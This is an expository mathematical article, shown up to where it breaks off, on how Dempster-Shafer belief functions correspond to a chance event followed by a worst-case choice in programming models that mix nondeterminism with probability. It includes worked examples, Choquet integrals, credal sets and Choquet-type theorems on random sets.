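# Dempster-Shafer belief functions as a special case of models that combine nondeterminism with probability

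## Probability, open choice and belief functions

Dempster-Shafer theory, or the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical theory of uncertainty. It is distinctive in letting a person attach weight to a set of possible answers without dividing it among the members of the set. The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book.

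Computer scientists developed very similar mathematics to reason about programs that toss coins at some points and at others leave a choice open for a user, a scheduler or a later designer to settle. Models that include both kinds of uncertainty are called models of mixed choice. In them, a belief function appears as a chance event followed by an open choice, so belief functions look like a special case of mixed choice. How far this is true depends on what one compares, and any comparison needs three descriptions of an uncertain outcome: a probability distribution, a set of options without probabilities, and a mass function.

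### Chance alone and choice alone

Suppose a question has four possible answers, a, b, c and d, exactly one of which is true. A probability distribution gives each answer a non-negative number, and the four numbers sum to 1. An event is any set of answers, such as {a, b}, and its probability is the sum of its members' numbers. Probabilities are therefore additive, meaning that if two events have no member in common, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The probabilities of an event and its complement (all the answers outside it) therefore sum to 1. Someone who gives {a, b} probability 0.7 must give {c, d} probability 0.3, even if they have no evidence for c or d. If each answer has a payoff, the distribution also determines an expected payoff, which is the average of the payoffs weighted by the probabilities.

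In a nondeterministic choice, we know which options are possible but nothing else about how the result comes about, so the options have no known probabilities. For example, a program may contain an instruction whose result can be b, c or d. This differs from a distribution that gives b, c and d a probability of one third each, although the two are easily confused. The distribution implies that b will turn up in about a third of a long run of trials, whereas the nondeterministic choice allows b to turn up with any frequency, from never to every time.

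Without probabilities, computer scientists can't average over the outcomes of a nondeterministic choice, so they judge it by its worst outcome (the demonic reading) or its best (the angelic reading). *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism* (2025) notes that most earlier work takes the demonic view, in which an adversary outside the programmer's control makes the choice. The paper itself takes the angelic view, in which the programmer controls the choice. A programmer who wants a guarantee that holds whatever happens will reason demonically even if hardware, rather than an adversary, makes the choice.

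Suppose options b, c and d have payoffs of 5, 2 and 9. The demonic value is the lowest payoff, 2, and the angelic value is the highest, 9. An event has payoff 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. The event {b, c} has demonic value 0, because d is a permitted result, and angelic value 1, because b and c are also permitted. An event's demonic value is 1 exactly when every option lies inside it, and its angelic value is 1 exactly when at least one option does. When the options are probability distributions, *Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)* (2024) takes the greatest lower bound of the expected payoffs over a set of distributions as the demonic value and the least upper bound as the angelic value.

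"Worst" and "best" depend on which outcomes count as good, and the two readings are easy to mix up when the event is a failure. *Mixed Nondeterministic-Probabilistic Automata* (2022) states the contrast for a requirement that a program may break. Under demonic choice the program breaks the requirement if some option breaks it, and under angelic choice only if every option does. For the paper's example, a small program with both coin tosses and choices, the calculation gives 0.6 for failure. The paper calls this figure a "probabilistic score" rather than a probability because the requirement depends on open choices as well as on chance.

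### Mass on sets

Like a probability distribution, a mass function assigns non-negative numbers that sum to 1, but it assigns them to non-empty sets of answers. The running example puts mass 0.7 on {a, b} and 0.3 on {b, c, d}. These are its focal sets, the sets with positive mass. Denœux (2016), in *Representation of evidence*, interprets the mass on a set as the probability that the evidence supports "the answer is in this set" and nothing more specific. The evidence therefore gives no ground for dividing the 0.7 between a and b, equally or otherwise.

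Two numbers describe an event. Its belief, Bel, is the total mass of the focal sets that lie wholly inside it. Its plausibility, Pl, is the total mass of the focal sets that overlap it. In symbols, with m for mass,

$$\mathrm{Bel}(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A} m(B),\qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset} m(B).$$

In the running example, the event {a, b} has belief 0.7 because it contains the focal set {a, b} but not {b, c, d}. Its plausibility is 1 because both focal sets overlap it.

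| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0 | 0.7 |
| {b} | 0 | 1 |
| {c} | 0 | 0.3 |
| {a, b} | 0.7 | 1 |
| {c, d} | 0 | 0.3 |
| {a, b, c} | 0.7 | 1 |
| {b, c, d} | 0.3 | 1 |
| {a, c, d} | 0 | 1 |
| {a, b, c, d} | 1 | 1 |

In the row for {b}, the plausibility is 1 because b belongs to both focal sets, so no part of the evidence counts against it. The belief is 0 because neither focal set forces b. Belief in the complement, {a, c, d}, is also 0. A belief of 0 in b means only that the evidence does not establish b, whereas a probability of 0 would mean certainty that the answer is something else. The plausibility of an event is always 1 minus the belief in its complement. For example, Pl({a}) = 1 − Bel({b, c, d}) = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

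Distributions and bare sets are the two extremes of this scheme. A distribution puts all the mass on single answers, say 0.7 on {a} and 0.3 on {c}. A set with one member lies inside an event exactly when it overlaps the event, so belief and plausibility both equal the ordinary probability. A bare set, say {b, c, d}, carries the whole mass of 1. An event then has belief 1 if it includes all of b, c and d, and 0 otherwise; it has plausibility 1 if it includes at least one of them, and 0 otherwise. These are the demonic and angelic values of the bare set. Denœux calls the two extremes "Bayesian" and "logical" mass functions. *Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) likewise presents the theory as an extension of probabilistic reasoning and of reasoning with sets, such as interval analysis, which computes with ranges of values.

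When the single focal set is the set of all possible answers, the mass function is called "vacuous", and users of the theory take it to represent total ignorance. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, argues for this with an example. Three slips of paper each carry a proposition, and exactly one proposition is true, but you have no idea what they say. By symmetry, you should believe each slip to the same degree. Smets adds that you have no reason to believe "slip 1 or slip 2" any more or less than slip 3. No probability distribution can meet both conditions, because equal probabilities would give each slip one third and the pair two thirds. The vacuous belief function, which assigns belief 0 to every event except the full set of answers, is the only belief function that meets both. A Bayesian would presumably reject Smets's added condition, because the truth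 is more likely to be on one of two slips than on the third. The argument therefore supports using a vacuous belief function only for people who accept that condition.

### From Dempster's map to Shafer's evidence

*Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (Dempster, 1967) describes how masses on sets can arise from two related questions. A probability distribution is available for the first question but not for the second, which is the question of interest. For each answer to the first question, a map gives the set of answers to the second that remain possible.

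Denœux illustrates the construction with a murder that has three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness, who is drunk with known probability 0.2, reports having seen a man. If the witness was sober, the murderer is Peter or John; if the witness was drunk, any of the three may be guilty. The map therefore carries probability 0.8 to {Peter, John} and 0.2 to {Peter, John, Mary}. The belief that the murderer is a man is 0.8, and Mary has belief 0 and plausibility 0.2. Peter and John each have belief 0 and plausibility 1, since the report does not distinguish between them.

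If the map always returned a single answer, it would turn the known probabilities into an ordinary distribution on the second question. A random variable works this way because it is a function with one value for each outcome. *On using random relations to generate upper and lower probabilities* replaces the function with a relation, which may link one outcome to several values. In *Belief in Belief Functions*, Laskey (2013) describes a "compatibility relation" between auxiliary hypotheses, which have probabilities, and sets of the hypotheses of interest.

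Because the map sends each first answer to a set of second answers, an event on the second question has both a lower and an upper probability. Dempster's paper, reprinted in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (Yager and Liu, 2007), defines the lower probability as the total probability of the first answers whose sets lie inside the event. This is the least probability that must reach the event. The upper probability is the total for first answers whose sets overlap the event, which is the most that can reach it. If some first answers lead to the empty set, Dempster removes them and rescales the remaining probabilities to total 1. Later authors call the lower and upper probabilities belief and plausibility. Every mass function on a finite set arises from such a map, since it is enough to have one first answer for each focal set. In the running example, a biased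 coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and the map sends heads to {a, b} and tails to {b, c, d}.

Dempster was working on a statistical problem. The statistician R. A. Fisher had proposed a "fiducial" argument that was meant to turn the probabilities in a statistical model into probabilities for the model's unknown parameters, without the prior distribution that Bayes's method requires. Most statisticians did not accept it. According to *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016), the argument also needed continuous data, and Fisher suggested in 1957 that conclusions from counts and other discontinuous data might have to take the form of intervals. Dempster developed that suggestion in his articles of the late 1960s, which also contained a rule for combining independent sources of information.

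Shafer attended Dempster's course on statistical inference at Harvard in the spring of 1971 and soon became more interested in the calculus than in its statistical use. By his own account, he found the ordinary rules of probability convincing for frequencies and objective chances but not for degrees of belief. He therefore reserved the word "probability" for the objective notion and built a separate theory of "belief" for evidence of any kind, such as testimony or clues. In the preface to *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, Shafer (1976) reinterprets Dempster's lower probabilities as degrees of belief, treats the rule for combining them as fundamental, and drops the idea that they are lower bounds over a class of Bayesian probabilities. The arithmetic of mass, belief and plausibility stayed the same. The computer scientist Jeff Barnett named the result "Dempster-Shafer" theory in 1981. Smets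 complains that the name lumps together several theories with different aims, and doubts that either founder would recognise a "Dempster-Shafer" model as his own.

Shafer later gave degrees of belief a meaning other than bounds on probabilities by comparing evidence to a coded message. Someone picks one of several codes at random, with known chances, and sends you a message in it without telling you which code it is. In the running example, the message means "a or b" if the sender used the first code, which had chance 0.7, and "b, c or d" if the sender used the second, which had chance 0.3. You still trust those chances after the message arrives, so you commit 0.7 of your belief to {a, b} and 0.3 to {b, c, d}. Saying that real evidence supports {a, b} to degree 0.7 means that it resembles such a message. Denœux cautions that although chance determines what the message means, we are not assuming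 that chance also picked the true answer.

An example from Smets shows the difference numerically. A witness whom you trust to degree 0.7 testifies that a killer is male, and beforehand you thought either sex equally likely. The usual probability calculation takes 0.7 for the case where the witness is reliable and adds half of the remaining 0.3, which gives 0.85. On Smets's analysis, the belief that the killer is male is 0.7 and the belief that the killer is female is 0, because unreliable testimony tells you nothing about the killer's sex and the 0.3 stays on the set {male, female}. Smets holds that the extra 0.15 should be added only if a random process had selected the killer from a population that is half male. Whether this is the right way to treat evidence has long been disputed, but the dispute is about what the numbers mean, not how belief and plausibility are defined.

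### Total monotonicity and the way back to the masses

So far masses have come first and beliefs have followed from them. One can also start from the other end, with a table of beliefs, and find out whether any mass function lies behind it. Shafer took this route in his doctoral dissertation of 1973, using as axioms some properties that Dempster had noticed. Belief in the empty set is 0 and belief in the set of all answers is 1. The remaining axiom is total monotonicity, a family of inequalities. For two events it reads

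$$\mathrm{Bel}(A\cup B)\;\geq\;\mathrm{Bel}(A)+\mathrm{Bel}(B)-\mathrm{Bel}(A\cap B).$$

An ordinary probability satisfies this with an equals sign. Belief functions need the inequality because a focal set can lie inside the union of two events without lying inside either. Take {a} and {b} in the running example: the left side is Bel({a, b}) = 0.7 and the right side is 0. For any number k of events the condition is

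$$\mathrm{Bel}(A_1\cup\dots\cup A_k)\;\geq\;\sum_{\emptyset\neq I\subseteq\{1,\dots,k\}}(-1)^{|I|+1}\,\mathrm{Bel}\Big(\bigcap_{i\in I}A_i\Big).$$

The right side adds the beliefs in the single events, subtracts the beliefs in their pairwise intersections, adds back the beliefs in their three-way intersections, and so on. Smets concedes that the meaning of these inequalities is not obvious for more than two events, and that the masses make it clearer. By inclusion-exclusion, the right side counts exactly once the mass of each focal set that lies inside at least one of the events. The left side also includes the masses of any focal sets that lie inside the union but not inside any single event. Since no mass is negative, the left side is at least as large as the right.

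That proves that every belief function is totally monotone. The converse also holds on a finite set, and the proof recovers the masses explicitly. The tool is Möbius inversion, a standard way of undoing a sum over subsets:

$$m(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A}(-1)^{|A|-|B|}\,\mathrm{Bel}(B).$$

Möbius inversion finds the mass of a set A by taking the belief in A, subtracting the beliefs in all subsets with one member fewer, adding those with two members fewer, and alternating in this way down to the empty set. For {a, b} this gives 0.7 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.7, which is the right mass. The set {a, b, c} also has belief 0.7, but all of it comes from {a, b}. Its two-member subsets have beliefs 0.7, 0 and 0, and its single members all have belief 0, so its mass is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. For the full set {a, b, c, d} the mass is 1 − (0.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0.3) + 0.7 − 0 = 0, where the bracket holds the beliefs in the three-member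 subsets and the 0.7 after it is the only non-zero belief in a pair.

The formula gives a result for any table of numbers, whether or not they are beliefs. The only possible problem is that a "mass" is negative, and total monotonicity rules this out. If a set A has at least two members, the events formed by leaving out one member at a time have A as their union. Moving every term of the total-monotonicity inequality for these events to the left side gives exactly m(A) ≥ 0. If A has one member, its mass equals its belief, which is not negative.

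Dempster's paper, in the reprint by Yager and Liu, contains a small example in which Möbius inversion gives a negative mass. There are three possible answers. Each single answer has lower probability 0, each pair has ½, and the full set has 1. These are the tightest lower bounds available to someone who knows only that no answer has a probability above ½. Möbius inversion gives each pair a mass of ½ and the full set a mass of 1 − 3/2 = −½. The two-event inequality holds for every pair of events, but the three-event inequality fails when the events are the three pairs of answers, because its left side is 1 and its right side is 3/2. These lower bounds therefore come from a set of distributions, but no mass function produces them.

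Some authors now define belief functions by total monotonicity and introduce the masses afterwards. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026), a survey that allows the prior in such a game to be a belief function, follows this order and treats ordinary probability as the case in which the monotonicity inequalities become equalities. On a finite set, the masses and the beliefs determine each other, so a comparison with models of mixed choice can begin from either.

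The claim that belief functions are a special case of mixed choice can then mean three things. It passes the test of states if every belief function corresponds to a state of the mixed-choice model. It passes the test of values if a belief function and its corresponding state always assign the same numbers to events and payoffs. It passes the test of operations if the mixed-choice model can do with its states what Dempster-Shafer theory does with belief functions, above all combine them and update them on new evidence.

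## Belief functions as chance followed by a worst-case choice

The idea of representing a nondeterministic choice with a relaxed form of probability grew out of work on security protocols, in which honest participants sometimes toss coins while an attacker on the network does whatever suits the attack. In *Une introduction aux capacités, aux jeux et aux prévisions*, Jean Goubault-Larrecq (2007) credits François Laviolette and Josée Desharnais with suggesting, in July 2003, a way to handle both. They proposed to keep one number for each event, as in probability, but to relax the rules until the numbers could also encode an adversary's choice. When a chance event comes first and the adversary's choice second, the relaxed probabilities are exactly the belief functions.

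### Unanimity games

When an adversary picks one answer from a non-empty set Q, the demonic value of an event A is the lowest probability of ending up in A. The function that gives each event its demonic value is the unanimity game of Q:

$$u_Q(A)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } Q\subseteq A,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The name comes from cooperative game theory, where a set function gives the amount each coalition of players can secure for itself. In this game, a coalition secures 1 if it contains every member of Q and 0 otherwise.

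A unanimity game is thus the belief function of a set with no probabilities attached. Conversely, every belief function on a finite set whose only values are 0 and 1 is a unanimity game. Suppose that A and B both have belief 1. Their union then has belief 1, and the two-event inequality gives Bel(A ∩ B) ≥ 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The events with belief 1 are therefore closed under intersection, and since the set is finite, they have a smallest member Q. An event has belief 1 exactly when it contains Q, so the belief function is u_Q. Goubault-Larrecq proves the same result for a wide class of infinite spaces in *De Groot Duality and Models of Choice*. The argument above uses only the two-event inequality, so the stronger inequalities of total monotonicity matter only when chance is involved.

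### Drawing the set by chance

Now let chance choose the set before the adversary picks from it. If chance draws the focal set Q with probability m(Q), the lowest probability of ending up in A is

$$\mathrm{Bel}(A)=\sum_{Q} m(Q)\,u_Q(A).$$

This is the definition of belief in another notation, since u_Q(A) is 1 when Q lies inside A and 0 otherwise. The running example, which comes from Goubault-Larrecq's lecture slides *An Introduction to Capacities, Games, and Previsions* (2007), becomes 0.7 u_{a,b} + 0.3 u_{b,c,d}. A diagram in the slides shows the biased coin toss leading to two choice points. The adversary sees how the coin landed and then picks an answer. To keep the answer out of {a, b, c}, the adversary must pick d, which is available only when the coin leads to {b, c, d}. This happens with probability 0.3, so the event {a, b, c} has belief 0.7.

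Each belief function has only one decomposition of this kind, because Möbius inversion recovers the masses from the beliefs. This can also be seen geometrically. Shafer's *Allocations of Probability* takes from the mathematician Gustave Choquet the result that the two-valued belief functions are the extreme points of the set of all belief functions. An extreme point is one that is not a mixture of other points, such as a corner of a triangle. On a finite set, the extreme points are the unanimity games, and each belief function is a mixture of them with its masses as the weights.

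Dempster's example of lower bounds that no mass function produces also has a formula of this type. With the answers numbered 1, 2 and 3, Goubault-Larrecq writes it as

$$\tfrac12\left(u_{\{1,2\}}+u_{\{1,3\}}+u_{\{2,3\}}-u_{\{1,2,3\}}\right).$$

Because of the negative weight, the formula does not describe a coin toss followed by a choice.

On a finite set, the belief functions are exactly the states of the model in which a probabilistic choice comes first and a demonic choice follows.

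### Averaging a payoff

An adversary who wants to keep a payoff f low will pick the member of the focal set Q where f is smallest. The expected payoff is then the sum, over all focal sets, of each set's mass times the minimum of f on that set. The test of values is whether this sum equals the value that the belief function assigns to f.

Belief functions are not additive, so we can't simply weight each payoff by the belief in its answer. In the running example every single answer has belief 0, and such a sum would always come to 0. The usual substitute is the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative payoff is

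$$\int f\,d\mathrm{Bel}=\int_0^\infty \mathrm{Bel}(\{x: f(x)>t\})\,dt.$$

The formula adds up, over all levels t, the belief that the payoff exceeds t. If Bel is replaced by an ordinary probability, the result is the expected payoff. The formula uses only the table of beliefs, not focal sets or adversaries.

To see that it agrees with the adversary's calculation, start with a single unanimity game. The event "the payoff exceeds t" has value 1 under u_Q as long as every member of Q pays more than t, which means as long as t is below the minimum of f on Q. The integrand is therefore 1 from 0 up to that minimum and 0 from there on, and the area under it is the minimum itself. A weighted sum of set functions has the same weighted sum of areas. Hence

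$$\int f\,d\mathrm{Bel}=\sum_Q m(Q)\,\min_{x\in Q} f(x).$$

Goubault-Larrecq borrows a phrase for the right-hand side from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, "a mean of mins".

Let the payoffs in the running example be f(a) = 1, f(b) = 4, f(c) = 2 and f(d) = 10. The minimum payoff is 1 on {a, b} and 2 on {b, c, d}, so the worst-case expected payoff is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. An angelic chooser would pick b from {a, b} and d from {b, c, d}, for an expected payoff of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8. The following table shows the same calculation by levels.

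| Level t | Answers that pay more than t | Width of the step | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | a, b, c, d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | b, c, d | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | b, d | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 to 10 | d | 6 | 0 | 0.3 |

Width times belief, summed over the rows, is 1 + 0.3 + 0 + 0 = 1.3. Width times plausibility, summed the same way, is 1 + 1 + 2 + 1.8 = 5.8. The angelic case works because plausibility is also a weighted sum of simple functions. Each of these functions gives an event 1 if it overlaps Q and 0 otherwise, and the integral of f for such a function is the maximum of f on Q. If some payoffs are negative, one can add a constant to make them all nonnegative, integrate, and then subtract the constant.

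The Choquet integral of a sum of payoffs can be larger than the sum of their integrals. For example, a second payoff of 10 − f(x) has a minimum of 6 on {a, b} and 0 on {b, c, d}, so its worst-case value is 4.2. Someone who holds both payoffs always receives 10, but the two worst-case values add up to only 5.5. This is because the adversary can pick different answers against each payoff when we value them separately, but must pick a single answer from each focal set when we value them together. The discrepancy disappears if the two payoffs never rank two answers in opposite orders, because then one pick from each focal set is worst for both. Such payoffs are called "comonotonic".

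### Splitting the masses

A third way to compute the worst-case value uses the belief function's credal set, which contains every distribution that gives each event at least its belief. The lower expectation of f is the smallest expected payoff among these distributions. In the running example, all but two of the conditions are redundant. Bel({a, b}) = 0.7 requires that c and d together have probability at most 0.3, and Bel({b, c, d}) = 0.3 requires that a have probability at most 0.7.

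Shafer pictures the probability as spread over the answers with "a limited freedom of movement". A portion committed to a set can move around inside it but can't leave. Fixing the position of every portion gives an ordinary probability distribution. For instance, if the 0.7 on {a, b} splits into 0.2 for a and 0.5 for b, and the 0.3 on {b, c, d} splits into 0.1 for c and 0.2 for d, then a, b, c and d have probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2.

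In general, a splitting assigns to each focal set Q some non-negative shares s_Q(x), one for each member x of Q, that add up to m(Q). The probability of x is the total of the shares it receives,

$$p(x)=\sum_{Q\ni x} s_Q(x).$$

Dividing s_Q(x) by m(Q) gives the probability that a randomising adversary picks x after chance has drawn Q. The splittings therefore give the distributions that an adversary can bring about, and these are the members of the credal set.

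Half of this follows directly from the definitions. If p comes from a splitting, all the mass of every focal set inside an event A stays in A, so p(A) is at least Bel(A).

For the converse, suppose that some distribution p gives every event at least its belief but that no splitting produces it. The distributions that splittings produce form a closed convex set, so by the separating hyperplane theorem there is a function f whose expected value is strictly lower under p than under any splitting. Adding a constant makes f non-negative without affecting the comparison. The lowest expected value that a splitting can reach comes from sending each mass to a member of its focal set where f is smallest, and by the previous result this value is the Choquet integral of f. The expected value under p is the same integral with p({f > t}) in place of Bel({f > t}). Since p gives every event at least its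 belief, the integral for p is at least as large as the Choquet integral. This contradicts the choice of f, so some splitting produces p.

The lower expectation over the credal set therefore equals the Choquet integral, and both equal the mean of minimums. In the running example, an adversary who does not randomise has two picks from {a, b} and three from {b, c, d}, and so has six strategies. Each strategy yields one corner of the credal set, and every other member is a mixture of corners.

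| Pick from {a, b} | Pick from {b, c, d} | Resulting distribution | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 0.7 on a, 0.3 on b | 1.9 |
| a | c | 0.7 on a, 0.3 on c | 1.3 |
| a | d | 0.7 on a, 0.3 on d | 3.7 |
| b | b | 1 on b | 4.0 |
| b | c | 0.7 on b, 0.3 on c | 3.4 |
| b | d | 0.7 on b, 0.3 on d | 5.8 |

The lowest and highest entries are again 1.3 and 5.8. The adversary gains nothing by randomising, because the expected payoff of a mixture lies between the lowest and highest expected payoffs of the strategies in it. Only the unmixed strategies therefore need checking. *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) uses the same shortcut to compute the lowest probability of an event, checking only the corners of a credal set. It applies the words "belief and plausibility" to the lowest and highest probabilities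 of any credal set. This report is stricter and calls a lowest probability a belief only if it is totally monotone, which for many credal sets it is not.

Two different belief functions never share a credal set. The lowest probability that the credal set allows for an event A is exactly Bel(A), because the adversary can pick an answer outside A from every focal set that has one. The credal set therefore determines all the beliefs, and Möbius inversion recovers the masses from them. Suppose we know only that a has probability at most 0.7 and that c and d together have probability at most 0.3. The lowest possible probability of {b, c, d} is then 0.3, and that of every smaller subset of {b, c, d} is 0. Möbius inversion recovers the mass of {b, c, d} as 0.3 − 0 + 0 = 0.3. We can therefore replace a belief function by its credal set without losing information, which matters for comparisons with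 models whose states are sets of distributions.

### Infinitely many answers

When an uncertain quantity has infinitely many possible values, there may be no focal set with positive mass. Suppose chance draws a number t uniformly between 0 and 1, and the adversary then reports any number within 0.1 of t. Each draw leaves the adversary an interval of options, but every particular interval has probability 0. The belief that the report lies strictly between 0.2 and 0.8 is the probability that the whole interval lies in that range. This requires t to be between 0.3 and 0.7, so the belief is 0.4. The plausibility is the probability that at least one option lies in that range, which requires t to be between 0.1 and 0.9, so it is 0.8. If the payoff is the reported number, the adversary reports t − 0.1 and the worst-case average is 0.4.

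A sum over focal sets no longer makes sense here, so a probability measure on a space of sets has to replace it. *Continuous Capacities on Continuous State Spaces* (Goubault-Larrecq, 2007) showed that belief functions still have this form under suitable conditions. Stating the theorem requires some topology.

A topology on a set of answers specifies which events are open. Edalat and colleagues follow a computer-science tradition in which open events are the observable ones: if an open event holds, a test can confirm it in finite time, but if the event does not hold, the test may run forever. The theorem covers only beliefs in open events. It also requires the belief function to be continuous, which means that when a family of open events grows towards its union, the beliefs in the members approach the belief in the union. A valuation is the corresponding version of a probability measure.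 It assigns numbers to open events and satisfies the two-event inequality as an equality. On most familiar spaces, a continuous valuation extends to an ordinary measure.

The adversary chooses from a set that is an element of the Smyth powerdomain, the standard space of demonic choices in program semantics. The elements of this powerdomain are the non-empty subsets of the answer space that are compact and saturated. A set is compact if every family of open sets that covers it has a finite subfamily that also covers it. It is saturated if it equals the intersection of the open sets that contain it. On the real line every set is saturated, and the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones, such as the intervals in the example. On a finite set in which every event is open, the elements are all the non-empty subsets. The powerdomain ranks a set above any larger set that contains it, because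 the smaller set gives the adversary fewer choices.

In the theorem, compactness ensures continuity. Suppose an adversary can pick any number strictly between 0 and 1. The open intervals from 1/n to 1 − 1/n grow with n and together cover all these numbers, but each interval leaves some out. Each interval therefore has belief 0 while their union has belief 1, so continuity fails. Goubault-Larrecq proves that a unanimity game is continuous exactly when its set is compact. Compactness also guarantees that a suitable payoff has a minimum on the set, so the adversary has a worst option to pick.

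For an open event U, write □U for the collection of sets in the Smyth powerdomain that lie inside U. Any continuous probability valuation P on the powerdomain yields a continuous belief function through the equation

$$\mathrm{Bel}(U)=P(\Box U),$$

so the belief in U is the probability that chance draws a set lying wholly inside U. This direction holds for every topological space. The theorem supplies the converse: for every continuous belief function there is exactly one continuous probability valuation P that satisfies the equation.

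The converse requires the space of answers to be locally compact and well-filtered. A space is locally compact if every open set containing a point also contains a compact neighbourhood of that point. It is well-filtered if, whenever the intersection of a shrinking family of compact saturated sets lies inside an open set, some member of the family does too. In the slides, Goubault-Larrecq lists finite spaces, n-dimensional real space and the continuous ordered spaces used by programming theorists as examples.

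The equality of values carries over with almost the same proof. The minimum of f on a set Q exceeds t exactly when Q lies inside the open event "f exceeds t". So for every t, the belief in that event equals the probability of drawing a set on which the minimum of f exceeds t. Integrating over t shows that the Choquet integral of f is the expected minimum of f on the random set.

Plausibilities correspond to chance followed by an angelic choice. Chance draws a non-empty closed set, which is an element of the Hoare powerdomain, and the plausibility of U is the probability that this set overlaps U. The average of f is then the expected value of its least upper bound on the drawn set. Goubault-Larrecq derives this version from the demonic one by a duality that swaps the demonic and angelic readings and leaves chance unchanged.

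On infinite sets, continuity excludes some belief functions that people might want. Let the answer be a whole number, with every event open, so that the compact sets are the finite ones. The vacuous belief function, which represents total ignorance, gives belief 0 to each event {0, 1, …, n} but belief 1 to their union. It is therefore not continuous, and the demonic theorem does not cover it. The angelic version does, because the set of all whole numbers is closed even though it is not compact.

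A worse case is the function that gives belief 1 to every event containing all but finitely many whole numbers, and belief 0 to all other events. It is totally monotone, but no number belongs to all the events with belief 1, so there is no set from which an adversary could pick. Shafer's account of Choquet's representation covers such functions by letting chance draw a filter (a collection of events closed under intersection and enlargement) instead of a set. Without some continuity condition, then, "chance followed by a choice from a set" does not describe every belief function.

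### Choquet's theorem on random sets

Goubault-Larrecq's theorem belongs to a line of results that began in pure mathematics. According to Keimel's *Choquet type theorems and continuous domains* (2010), Choquet proved in 1954 that a measure on the compact subsets of a locally compact space, which describes a random compact set, is determined by the probabilities that the set lies inside each open set. He also proved that the functions that give these probabilities are exactly the totally monotone, continuous ones. Choquet's spaces were Hausdorff, meaning that any two distinct points have open sets around them that do not overlap. Keimel compares the result with the distribution function of a random number, where the probabilities of falling below each value x determine the whole distribution.

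Keimel's proof also explains why total monotonicity is the right condition. A set lies inside both U and V exactly when it lies inside U ∩ V. By inclusion-exclusion, the probability that the random set lies inside U or inside V must therefore be

$$\mathrm{Bel}(U)+\mathrm{Bel}(V)-\mathrm{Bel}(U\cap V).$$

Similar formulas hold for any finite number of open sets, and continuity extends them to all open collections of sets, so they determine P uniquely. For P to exist, a larger collection must never receive a smaller probability. Every set inside U or inside V is also inside U ∪ V, so Bel(U ∪ V) must be at least the sum above, which is the two-event inequality. The inequalities for three or more events follow from the same requirement.

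Statisticians know the theorem in a form for random closed sets, which starts from the probability that the random set intersects a given test set, which is the test set's plausibility. Terán, in *Choquet Theorem for Random Sets in Polish Spaces and Beyond*, points out that Choquet's work was not explicitly about the distributions of random sets, and that Georges Matheron gave a proof in those terms in 1972. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Choquet-Kendall-Matheron theorem* credits David Kendall with an independent proof. In 1989 Tommy Norberg used order theory to extend the theorem to some non-Hausdorff spaces. Terán drops the assumption of local compactness from the closed-set version, so it also covers the infinite-dimensional spaces that probability theorists use for random functions.

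Computer scientists need the non-Hausdorff case because their spaces of data come with an order, in which a partial result lies below the complete results it might become. Every open set that contains the partial result also contains those completions, so the Hausdorff condition fails. Goubault-Larrecq and Keimel (2011), in *Choquet–Kendall–Matheron theorems for non-Hausdorff spaces*, proved versions for demonic choice, angelic choice and "erratic" choice, which tracks both what may happen and what must happen. The mathematics of the 2007 theorem owes a great deal to Choquet, but the computer scientists extended it to ordered spaces and interpreted the random set as the options open to an adversary.

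### One-to-one, but with a different order

The correspondence matches the states one to one but does not preserve their order, although Goubault-Larrecq wrote it with the sign for an isomorphism in the 2007 slides. *De Groot Duality and Models of Choice* withdraws two of the earlier results because the order is not preserved. A counterexample needs only three answers, x, y and z, and works whether or not the answers are themselves ordered. One program draws {x, y} or {y, z} with probability ½ each. Another draws {y} or {x, y, z} with probability ½ each. The second program is at least as good when judged by beliefs, because it gives every event at least as much belief as the first does, and it gives {y} ½ instead of 0. But the first program always draws a set that leaves out x or z, while the second does so only half the time, so the second is not at least as good when judged by the sets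 that the adversary receives.

Ordering belief functions by their beliefs is equivalent to ordering them by their Choquet integrals. If one belief function gives every event at least as much belief as another, it also gives every payoff at least as high an integral, because the integral adds up beliefs. Conversely, the integral of a payoff that is 1 on an event and 0 elsewhere is the belief in that event. The broader models of mixed choice, which Goubault-Larrecq (2024) calls the "prevision models", use the same order. In these models, a state is a rule that assigns a value directly to each payoff, and one state ranks above another if its values are at least as high. Every continuous belief function becomes such a state through its Choquet integral, and different belief functions become different states with their order preserved.

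Belief functions therefore pass the tests of states and values in the prevision models too, though on infinite spaces this requires the continuity condition. These models also contain demonic states that don't correspond to any belief function, and running one belief function after another can produce such a state.

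## When the open choice comes before the chance event

In a belief function the adversary chooses after the chance event, but models of mixed choice also allow the opposite order. Some of the resulting states have no mass function, so belief functions are a proper special case of mixed choice.

### Two coins in two orders

Suppose an adversary picks "same" or "different". A machine then tosses a fair coin and sets a second coin to match or differ from the first, according to the adversary's choice. HT means "first coin heads, second coin tails", and similarly for the other outcomes. HH and TT each have probability ½ under "same", while HT and TH each have probability ½ under "different".

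The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that the adversary can give it. The first coin lands heads with probability ½ whatever the adversary picks, and so does the second. At least one coin shows heads with probability ½ under "same" and 1 under "different", so the lower probability is ½. Both coins show heads with probability ½ or 0, so the lower probability is 0. For these numbers to be beliefs, the two-event inequality would have to hold for "first heads" and "second heads":

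$$\tfrac12\;\geq\;\tfrac12+\tfrac12-0=1.$$

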